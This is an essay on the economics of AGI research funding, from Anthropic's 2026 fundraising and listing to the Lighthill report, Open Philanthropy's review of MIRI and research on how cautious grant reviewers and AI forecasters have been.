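Financial investors followed the suppliers. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Founders Fund, whose partner Thiel had thought DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream in 2012, co-led the round. In May Anthropic raised a further $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

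Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it, according to passages of the prospectus quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The difference of $9.4 billion is a rough measure of the investors' money it had used up in five and a half years, and is about 70 times what donors gave OpenAI. Customers had paid for much of the company's growth. Anthropic still needed the unspent billions from investors, because a company cannot sign computing contracts on this scale unless its suppliers believe it can pay.

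Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock at $83 a share, and a private sale added $26 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which supply Anthropic's chips and data centres, were among the leading buyers in the private sale. The shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.27 trillion. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) put its cash at about $230 billion afterwards.

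Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion at the offer price and Google's about $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Neither company gained much formal control, because their shares carry no ordinary votes. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But a company that supplies Anthropic's computers has influence even without votes, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that relying on investors who are also suppliers, customers and competitors could create conflicts of interest.

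### Billion-dollar first rounds

Investors who had seen OpenAI and Anthropic grow began to offer new laboratories far more than the £1.7 million DeepMind raised in its first round. The table shows the first large rounds of four laboratories, none of which had a product when it raised the money.

| Laboratory and founder | First large round | Lead investors | Valuation | Stated approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
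| Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever | $1 billion, September 2024 | No single lead; Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and others | About $5 billion | Go straight to a safe superintelligence without selling anything first; method secret |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati | $2 billion, July 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $12 billion | AI that people can adapt to their needs and work with through speech and images |
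| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions | $3.5 billion before the new money | World models, which learn to predict how physical situations develop |
| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Sequoia and Lightspeed | $5.1 billion | Reinforcement learning from a system's own experience instead of human data |

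These prices make sense only if a successful laboratory could become extremely valuable. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for a fifth of a laboratory, and its stake is later diluted to a tenth. If the laboratory has a one in twenty chance of success, it must be worth $600 billion when it succeeds for the fund to triple its money on average. Anthropic's listing makes that figure believable in 2026. In September 2024 no AI laboratory was worth close to that much, so Safe Superintelligence's first investors must have thought its odds were better, accepted a lower return, or expected a large company to buy it.

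The high cost of computing may also push newcomers towards other methods. A billion dollars would have covered less than two weeks of OpenAI's costs in 2025. A new laboratory that spends it copying OpenAI will stay behind, so its founders need a reason to think they can get further with less money.

Yann LeCun and David Silver each propose an alternative to language models trained on human writing. LeCun has argued for years that a system trained to predict the next word will never understand the physical world. His alternative turns a scene into a compact summary and learns to predict the next summary, leaving out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. A later version learned by playing against itself, without any human games. He wants to extend that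 method to knowledge in general because he thinks a system trained on human writing will find it hard to get beyond what people already know. This is difficult because most of the world lacks the exact rules and clear winner that Go has.

Thinking Machines Lab is closer to the dominant method. Its first product, released in October 2025, was a service for adapting existing language models. Safe Superintelligence is harder to place because it keeps its method secret. But Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that building ever larger versions of current systems would not be enough, and that the field needed new ideas again. He had told Musk something similar in 2016.

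The four rounds total about $5.1 billion. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which are pursuing alternative approaches, received $2.1 billion, or about 42% of the total. That $2.1 billion is about 3% of what Anthropic raised in May 2026 alone. Both laboratories still train large neural networks, so the range of approaches funded is narrower than the founders' disagreements suggest. None of the $5.1 billion went to hand-coded knowledge, a designed cognitive architecture or a detailed model of the brain. Those approaches still depend mostly on grants and on patrons such as Jed McCaleb.

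Founders' reputations seem to explain more of the funding than their approaches do. Sutskever helped create the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer. LeCun published his design in 2022, while working at Meta. Anyone could have started a company to pursue it, but investors offered a billion dollars only when LeCun himself left Meta. John Carmack raised $20 million in 2022 for a company that works on reinforcement learning, and Silver raised 55 times as much four years later. Part of that gap must come from the change in the market, and part from Silver's much stronger record in the field. No unknown founder with an unusual design seems to have raised a first round of this size.

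Silver's record is at least relevant to his approach. Backing well-known researchers also limits investors' losses, because large companies will pay a great deal for such people, so investors may recover much of their money even if the approach fails. But only people who have already succeeded can raise money this way, and in AI nearly all of them made their names in deep learning.

Founders can also leave. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and its first chief executive, went to Meta in 2025, less than a year after the company's first funding round. Thinking Machines Lab lost one co-founder to Meta that October and two more to OpenAI the following January.

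## Why funders rely on academic advisers, and what they have been told

Investors could offer David Silver a billion dollars without understanding his method, because he had already built systems that his whole field admired. A funder who meets an unknown founder with an unusual design has no such record to judge. The founder may have a good degree, but that is little evidence that a particular theory of intelligence is right. Most funders are then in the position that Robert Morison admitted to in 1955, and they ask a professor, which seems sensible. The call is easy to make, and people are less likely to blame a funder who followed expert advice.

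### What an adviser stands to gain and lose

Professors look foolish when they endorse a project that fails, but their reputations usually don't suffer when they advise against one that would have succeeded, because the project is abandoned and nobody finds out.

Suppose success would be worth a hundred times what a project costs, so a donor should fund anything with more than a 1% chance. A professor advising the donor gains some credit for endorsing a success, loses the same amount for endorsing a failure, and risks nothing by saying no. The professor therefore does best to endorse only projects that are more likely than not to work, and rejects those with a chance between 1% and 50% that the donor should fund. If a failure hurts the professor three times as much as a success helps, the threshold rises to 75%.

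Real advisers are more varied than this. One who speaks privately to a friend risks little either way, and one who hopes for a gift to their own department may steer the money there. Many say what they think. But an honest answer can do the same damage, since "it will probably fail" is true of almost everything in that range, and a donor may hear it as "don't fund it" even when the professor's incentives play no part. Donors could avoid some of this by asking for a probability instead of a recommendation.

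Professors also judge by the standards of their own field, where good work means proving a difficult theorem or getting a better score on a known task. Someone designing a whole mind may do neither for years.

### Ben Goertzel's complaint

Ben Goertzel has given the fullest first-hand account from an applicant's side. In 2010 he and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog, and he estimated the cost of building it. He wanted ten AI programmers, five more to make the software run well on many machines, five people for robotics, five for virtual worlds, and eight managers and support staff. At about $130,000 for each of the 33, plus hardware and an office, this came to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Moving abroad might reduce the total to $10 million. The result would be an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that could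 respond sensibly to a request to build something surprising out of blocks. Researchers would then teach it.

Goertzel had talked to a fair number of people rich enough to fund AGI research. He wrote that many were interested and would have paid if they had been confident of success, but he did not know how to convince them. His book was too long for a donor to read, and his conference papers were too short to support a serious judgement. If a donor asked the AI expert at the local university, the expert would probably say that human-level AI was "centuries off". Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom many people considered wildly optimistic, gave a date of 2029, so Goertzel joked that investors would start worrying about it around 2025.

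His remaining hope was a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik had done for spaceflight. But he needed money to build one, because OpenCog covered perhaps 40% of the full design.

Goertzel named no donor who had consulted a professor and then declined, so his account of what the experts told donors is a guess about what usually happened. It is also hard to tell how interested the donors were. Donors can easily tell an applicant that they would pay if they were confident, and some may have been too polite to mention doubts about him or his design.

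The imagined professor's forecast that AGI was centuries away looks bad now, since even the 2026 expert panel's median date of 2050 is only 40 years after Goertzel wrote. But the professor could still have been right to doubt Goertzel's project. Goertzel expected an AI with a toddler's abilities in three to eight years with full funding, and OpenCog had still not produced one by 2026.

The reason for a refusal matters even when the refusal is correct. Suppose a donor in 2010 thought AGI had an even chance of arriving within a few decades, and CogPrime had a 1 in 50 chance of being the design that achieved it. The $25 million would buy a 1% chance of AGI, or $2.5 billion per success, which would be a bargain. If CogPrime's chance was 1 in 50,000, the price per success would be $2.5 trillion. The donor needed help telling these two cases apart, and an opinion about which century AGI will arrive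 in would not provide it.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, one adviser's opinion affected the funding of a whole field. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, had helped set up a large AI department at Edinburgh in 1966 under Donald Michie. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, recounts that by the early 1970s the council was worried that the research was not delivering what its supporters had promised. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, were also asking for expensive American computers. According to Howe, in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, the council was also concerned because it had heard that Michie and his senior colleagues were quarrelling.

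Brian Flowers, the head of the council, asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids and held the Cambridge chair of mathematics that had once been Newton's. He had no special knowledge of AI, which the council considered an advantage because he would be unbiased. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that the council had steered him at the outset. Agar also found Lighthill's expenses claim, for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

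Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it early the next year with four replies, together now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He sorted AI research by purpose. Some of it aimed at advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Some used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Lighthill approved of both, though he found their progress disappointing. He called the work between them "building robots", a category that included chess programs and programs that stacked imaginary blocks on a table. These had no practical use and did not explain the brain. He thought they were worth funding only if they supplied ideas to the other two kinds of work, which they had largely failed to do in his view.

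Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying sequences of steps soon has too many to try. With 30 options at each step, there are 810,000 sequences of four steps and about 590 trillion of ten. Programmers could cut the search down with heuristics, or rules of thumb, but he pointed out that these came from people who already understood the particular problem. The best chess programs played like a decent county club player, and he credited most of that to the human knowledge in their scoring rules. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

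Lighthill considered the best evidence against his view. Terry Winograd's program, which had appeared less than two years before, let a person type ordinary English sentences about a table of blocks, and it would carry out instructions and answer questions. This was the nearest thing the field had to Goertzel's Sputnik, and some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their optimism. He praised the program at length, but it didn't change his mind. He argued that the method would fail on a wider subject because a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks. He was right about that, since nobody managed to extend the program very far.

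The five contributors gave quite different advice, and most of it suited their own line of work.

| Contributor | Field and university | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| James Lighthill | Applied mathematics, Cambridge | Automation and brain research have promise; the general work between them is failing |
| Stuart Sutherland | Experimental psychology, Sussex | Support basic AI for its own sake, but build up slowly |
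| Roger Needham | Computing, Cambridge | Agree broadly with Lighthill; have no policy for or against "AI" as such |
| Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Theoretical psychology, Edinburgh | Value AI mainly for what it can teach about human thought |
| Donald Michie | Machine intelligence, Edinburgh | Encourage basic AI and buy an American computer for it |

Sutherland wrote the strongest reply. He said that the middle category had its own aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, and that most of the field's new ideas had come from there. He argued that everyone in AI had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. Nobody could yet know whether heuristics could overcome it on a large body of knowledge, so Lighthill's pessimism was "almost an act of faith". But Sutherland thought that much British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories,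 and he advised against spending a sum like £1 million at once. He wanted to send young researchers to the United States and give five to seven years of generous support to anyone in Britain who proved capable of important work.

Michie attacked Lighthill's methods. Lighthill acknowledged the help of about fifty people, including the leading Americans, but Michie said he had only read their publications and never asked their opinion. Michie also implied that Lighthill had come to Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robots. Lighthill's three-part map closely resembled one that Michie had drawn for the council in the 1960s, with a question mark on the bridge in the middle. Agar thinks Lighthill must have got the map from Michie, directly or indirectly.

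John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, reviewed the collection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* and made much the same objection as Sutherland, that the three categories left no room for AI's main scientific purpose. This is a serious fault in Lighthill's argument, because almost any young science will look like a failure if judged only by what it has already contributed to neighbouring fields. Agar traces this standard to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. McCarthy also criticised his own field. He complained that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he rated the field's success so far as only moderate.

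Lighthill had made no costed recommendations, but money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. In 1974 the University of Edinburgh merged most of its AI groups into one department and put Michie in a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins, who had sided with Lighthill against his colleague, left for Sussex. By 1979 the department had only four academic staff (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024, *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*). That number may partly reflect a transfer within the university, because two of the department's best-known researchers moved to computer science that year. A government programme in 1983 helped the staff grow from four to fifteen. By then Needham had co-written a new review for the council that recommended strengthening Edinburgh.

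Lighthill never thought he had done any harm. In 1982 he wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because it let the university reorganise the work and sideline Michie. If the quarrel was a large part of the council's problem, judging the whole field was a poorly targeted way to solve it.

The damage was also mostly limited to Britain. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's, and it had other funders, although the Defense Department was attaching more conditions to its money at about the same time. The historian Haigh notes that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or 23% a year. A researcher whom one national council had turned away could still go abroad, as Geoffrey Hinton did after a doctorate at Edinburgh under Longuet-Higgins. Research on neural networks,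 the approach that eventually worked, was part of the brain modelling that Lighthill wanted to keep, though he valued it for explaining brains and not as a way to build a general machine.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy took far more care in seeking advice. In 2016 it was considering a large grant to MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, which by then was doing safety research and no longer trying to build AGI. The case is still useful because the funder faced the same difficulty. The work was unusual and belonged to no established field, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge it.

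MIRI supplied five recent results, chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do. Four dealt with how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, and the fifth with how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself. Four of the five results existed as papers, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans, nearly as long as an average venture capital firm spends on an entire investment. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

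The advisers were mostly unimpressed, comparing the combined output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would do much to make AI safer, especially if deep learning led to very powerful AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning is behind all the leading systems, so that part of the advice has held up well.

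Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. But it gave $500,000, "despite our strong reservations". It was unsure of its own verdict, and it noticed that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most hopeful about MIRI. It wanted a wider range of ideas in a small field, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem of AI safety long before most people took an interest. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

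The advisers were not neutral, since all four had just co-written a paper proposing a different, more practical set of safety problems, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work on those. Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI. The foundation believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers avoid safety work for fear of being linked with MIRI. That is fairly direct evidence that reputation affects what academics will support, though MIRI was partly responsible for its own reputation.

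In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. But it argued that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to a much better result called logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, had predicted the reception, giving one of those papers an 8% chance of impressing the outside reviewers and the other 20%. In the discussion under MIRI's fundraising appeal that autumn, he said that one of the proofs had taken less than a week. The hard part, he said, had been noticing which problem to solve, which is much harder for reviewers to assess than a proof. He also blamed himself for explaining MIRI's reasoning badly to Dewey.

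MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the bad reviews were almost no evidence about its progress. But a group doing poor work could make the same claim, and Gregory Lewis, a participant in that discussion, thought poor work was the likelier explanation. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent 100 hours on its work. If even he could not see the value, Lewis wrote, the excuse made MIRI sound "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Lewis bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

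He lost, and the winner had him send the money to MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. At $1.25 million a year, this was five sixths of the annual sum it had refused the year before. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a researcher who was interested in safety and regarded as outstanding in the machine-learning field. Open Philanthropy had not found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic. It had also made other grants in the area since, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now saw a real chance that MIRI's work would turn out to be extremely valuable.

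When many people read a laboratory's work, one of them could be enthusiastic by chance. If 14 people each have a 5% chance of being excited by weak work, there is a 51% chance that at least one will be. Open Philanthropy had some protection against this because the enthusiastic reviewer had exceptional standing and the result was newer and stronger than the papers the others had read. It also said it would not have made such a grant to just any laboratory based on one review.

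### When to follow an adviser

The best argument for deferring to academic advisers is that most proposals to build AGI have failed and insiders' forecasts were often poor. In 1972 respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill reported that students of the subject generally expected no general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge to appear in the twentieth century, and they were right. McCarthy bet £250 that chess programs would do much better by 1978, and lost. A funder who listened to Lighthill, a mathematician with 39 days' experience of AI, would have had more accurate expectations than one who listened to some of the field's leading researchers. Some of Lighthill's own forecasts were also wrong. He thought reading handwriting was "completely out of reach",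 but computers were doing it commercially before the century ended.

A rich donor with no technical knowledge could easily judge worse than either, because founders are persuasive and the donor has little to go by except the founder's manner.

However, an adviser can easily be right about failures when nearly every proposal fails. If one proposal in fifty is sound, an adviser who rejects them all unread is right 98% of the time. An adviser's usefulness depends on how their answers differ between sound and unsound proposals. Suppose a cautious expert endorses 20% of sound proposals and 2% of unsound ones, while a layman endorses 60% and 50%.

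| | Chance that the proposal is sound |
|---|---|
| Before anyone has judged it | 2% |
| After the layman likes it | 2.4% |
| After the expert endorses it | 17% |
| After the expert rejects it | 1.6% |

With these figures, the expert's approval is strong evidence that a proposal is sound, while the layman's is almost no evidence. But the expert's rejection hardly changes the odds, because the expert would have rejected most sound proposals too. A funder should therefore take a cautious expert's "yes" very seriously and treat a "no" as roughly what it expected. Open Philanthropy did something like this in 2017. A less cautious expert's rejection is more informative. If an expert endorses 90% of sound proposals, a rejection cuts the chance that a proposal is sound from 2% to 0.2%, and the funder should usually decline to fund it.

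Funders who defer to experts must also choose which experts to trust. Lighthill, Michie and Sutherland all had good credentials, but each would have given the research council a different answer. When nobody has yet built a technology, a funder can't pick the right expert by looking at who has succeeded.

A layman can sometimes judge an expert's reasons without being able to judge the expert's work. Before it funded any AI research, Open Philanthropy talked to senior computer scientists and searched for good arguments that the risks of advanced AI were not worth preparing for. It found that many critics dismissed the idea of machines with hostile emotions, when the worry was about a machine that competently pursues a badly specified goal. Noticing that mismatch doesn't require technical training. But a funder who already wants to go ahead can always decide that the critics have missed the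 point. Open Philanthropy published notes of several of these conversations, so other people could check whether the critics had.

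## What has been measured about expert caution

A funder can give an expert's rejection less weight only if the expert also rejects many sound proposals. Economists have looked for this kind of caution mostly in medical research, where agencies judge thousands of applications a year. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on proposals to build AGI. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of AI papers and from experts' forecasts of AI progress, some of which can now be checked against what happened.

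Most of the research measures how much reviewers mark down new or risky ideas. It is much harder to find out whether the lower scores are justified.

### Experiments with reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran their experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They gave each of 142 researchers 15 proposals, drawn at random from 150, to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. A librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature.

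Boudreau and colleagues found that, after adjusting for topic, length and the applicant's record, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points less than the least novel one. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this gap. Among fairly conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. Without the adjustments, the gap is only a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues trust the adjusted figure because further adjustments did not shrink it, but they concede that very novel ideas may really be worse on average.

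Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own. Those who had published on the disease in question scored proposals 0.37 points lower than those who had not, and the closest reviewers scored them about one point lower than the most distant. Because reviewers were assigned at random, specialists can't simply have received weaker proposals. Boudreau and colleagues found little sign of rivalry and think specialists notice more flaws. The reviewers were anonymous, so fear for their reputations probably doesn't explain much of the difference either.

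Reviewers may become harsher still when they see each other's scores. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two medical competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other experts. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, on scales that ran to 8 or 9, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Lane and colleagues worry that panels that share scores will favour proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses.

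The effect on a typical decision would be small. If two reviewers score a proposal 8 and 4, their average would fall from 6 to about 5.85 after they compare scores. The imbalance is also less certain than the main figures suggest, because reviewers who started with very high scores could only see lower ones. Reviewers with middling scores could see either, and they lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The difference between those changes is well within the margin of error, though the difference widens after adjustment for the original score. Lane and colleagues did not test whether novel proposals lost more than others.

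*Peer review* (2022) reports an experiment in which reviewers read mock comments on a proposal. The risks in those comments predicted the reviewers' scores better than the strengths did. A high-risk project with a huge potential payoff will do badly under such scoring, especially if reviewers must give a single overall score. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment to test whether other ways of scoring would reveal this aversion to risk.

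### Renewals at the US National Institutes of Health

The awards in these experiments were small, and reviewers may behave differently when a laboratory's survival is at stake. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant periods from 1980 to 2015 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. They measured risk in four ways and compared how often NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants and the safest tenth.

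| What made the grant risky | Drop in renewal rate | Drop as a share of the safest tenth's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its results were extreme, whether good or bad | 9.5 percentage points | 20.5% |
| It disrupted earlier research instead of building on it | 11.1 percentage points | 24.4% |
| The scientist moved away from their own earlier work | 6.9 percentage points | 15.2% |
| Few others in the field were studying the subject | 4.0 percentage points | 9.5% |

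The penalty was larger for new investigators, who have less of a track record to reassure a panel. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a similar pattern at the European Research Council, where applicants who had published risky research won fewer grants.

However, novelty by itself was associated with a higher chance of renewal at NIH, which seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues. Both findings may be right, because the medical school's reviewers were judging untried ideas, while a renewal panel sees several years of results. A new idea may look less risky once it has started to work.

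Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty for risk is excessive. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if reviewers had held risky work to a higher standard. The penalty also seems steeper for novel research, where exploration should be most valuable. This evidence is suggestive, but patent citations reflect only one kind of value. Azoulay and Greenblatt also inferred risk from how the research turned out, so part of the penalty may be for failure. But they could study only projects that had already won a grant, and they expect the penalty to be larger among all applications.

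### Whether reviewers can recognise good work

Reviewers who know a field well may also want to promote it. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased about them. Overall, their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt.

Li's 2013 draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* covers almost 100,000 applications. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. She then compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. But the link between scores and research quality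 was also more than 50% stronger for applicants with such a connection. By Li's estimate, ignoring these connections would have lowered the quality of the research NIH funded by 2% to 3%.

The reviewers Li studied favoured their own area, whereas those in the medical-school experiment judged theirs more harshly. This may be because NIH panel members know who the applicants are, argue about them in a meeting, and may want more money for their field. An unusual AGI project could be at a double disadvantage, since the nearest specialist would see its flaws and nobody on the panel would have a stake in its approach.

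NIH review scores give some indication of a proposal's quality. Among about 137,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%, even among applicants with similar records. The scores were especially good at separating the very best proposals from the good ones, which is evidence against the view that panels can't recognise important work.

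All of those grants were funded, so they are weak evidence about the proposals that panels rejected. About 1% were funded despite very poor scores, mostly because NIH officials made an exception, and these did better than expected from their scores. Officials can apparently spot some good projects that a panel dislikes, at least if they rarely overrule it.

Other studies found weaker links between scores and results. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) cites a study of 6,873 American heart, lung and blood grants, in which the scores were barely better than chance at identifying grants that led to a very highly cited paper. Luck also plays a part, since 59% of the funded grants in an Australian competition would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers.

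### Reviews of AI papers

Agencies usually fund the proposals with the highest average scores. *Choose Your Moments* notes that this works against novel ideas, which rarely get high marks from everyone. Some funders have therefore tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject.

Haining Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading deep-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. Wang used later citations to judge which papers would have been worth rescuing. Papers with the best average scores outperformed those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points. The papers with a lone enthusiast did about as well as papers drawn by lottery.

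This counts against backing a project mainly because one expert loves it, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2017. But a reviewer can give high scores to many proposals and can use a golden ticket only once, so the ticket may show more conviction. Citation counts also tend to be higher for work that many other researchers can use straight away.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured how far papers submitted to ICLR went on to disrupt earlier lines of research. Review scores were essentially unrelated to disruptiveness. Accepted and rejected papers were about equally disruptive on average, and 10.3% of the rejected papers reached the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. If reviewers had been strongly biased against disruptive work, the rejected papers should have been clearly more disruptive. Reviewers seem to have been unable to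 recognise disruptive work, so funders have little reason to treat their approval or rejection as evidence of how much a paper will change the field.

Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores only weakly predict citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found a correlation of 0.15 between the two across 4,920 accepted ICLR papers, so scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in citations.

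### Grants that tolerate failure

Cautious reviewers also influence what scientists attempt. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. A less daring scientist would have done so, but Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no good results in time. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for what it made possible.

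Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* before comparing NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity. The institute chooses people instead of projects, appoints them for five years, and usually renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of money while they look for other funding. A typical NIH grant at the time lasted three to five years and paid for specific planned work.

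The institute picks very good scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations than any they had written before their appointment. If the institute had only chosen better people, its scientists should have had fewer flops, so they were probably taking more risks.

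The institute did not assign its appointments at random, and they also bring money and prestige, so some of the effect may have other causes. This is still better evidence for long, flexible grants than the success of CIFAR's programme, because it includes a comparison group. It applies most clearly to scientists who already have excellent records.

### How experts have forecast AI

Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and a colleague surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance that it would by 2040. To pass, a machine must be mistaken for a person in a typed conversation. AI Impacts suspects the group was unusually optimistic, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to attend a conference about it.

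Their timing now looks reasonable, or even cautious. In 2025, judges in a five-minute Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But Baum and his colleagues had encouraged anyone who asked to assume a one-hour test, which is harder.

The group did worse on questions that mattered more to a funder. A strong majority expected integrative designs, which combine several methods, to contribute more to human-level AI than any narrow technical approach. Goertzel's own project was integrative. The participants also thought that an extra $100 billion would bring their dates forward by only a few years, although a typing error meant that some of them were asked about $1 billion. But deep learning has got further than its rivals partly because its developers spent far more on computing. AGI enthusiasts have been most clearly overoptimistic about their own designs, as Goertzel was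 about OpenCog.

Katja Grace later led much larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. The date hardly changed in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT was released before the next survey, in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part and the date moved to 2047. A 13-year shift in a single year suggests that researchers had not allowed enough for rapid progress in their earlier forecasts.

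The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When the 2023 survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. A donor who phones one professor gets an answer to one wording, and may not realise how much the answer depends on that wording.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared experts' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

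| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI matches the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | Even odds by about 2050 | Happened in 2025 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | Even odds by about 2022 | Had not happened by then |
| Experts, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
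| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |

The experts were too cautious about the Olympiad, and the superforecasters were even more cautious. Across that question and three other tests of AI, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters have no academic reputation in AI to protect, so a professor's incentives can't explain their mistake. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, which usually works well but can fail when a field speeds up.

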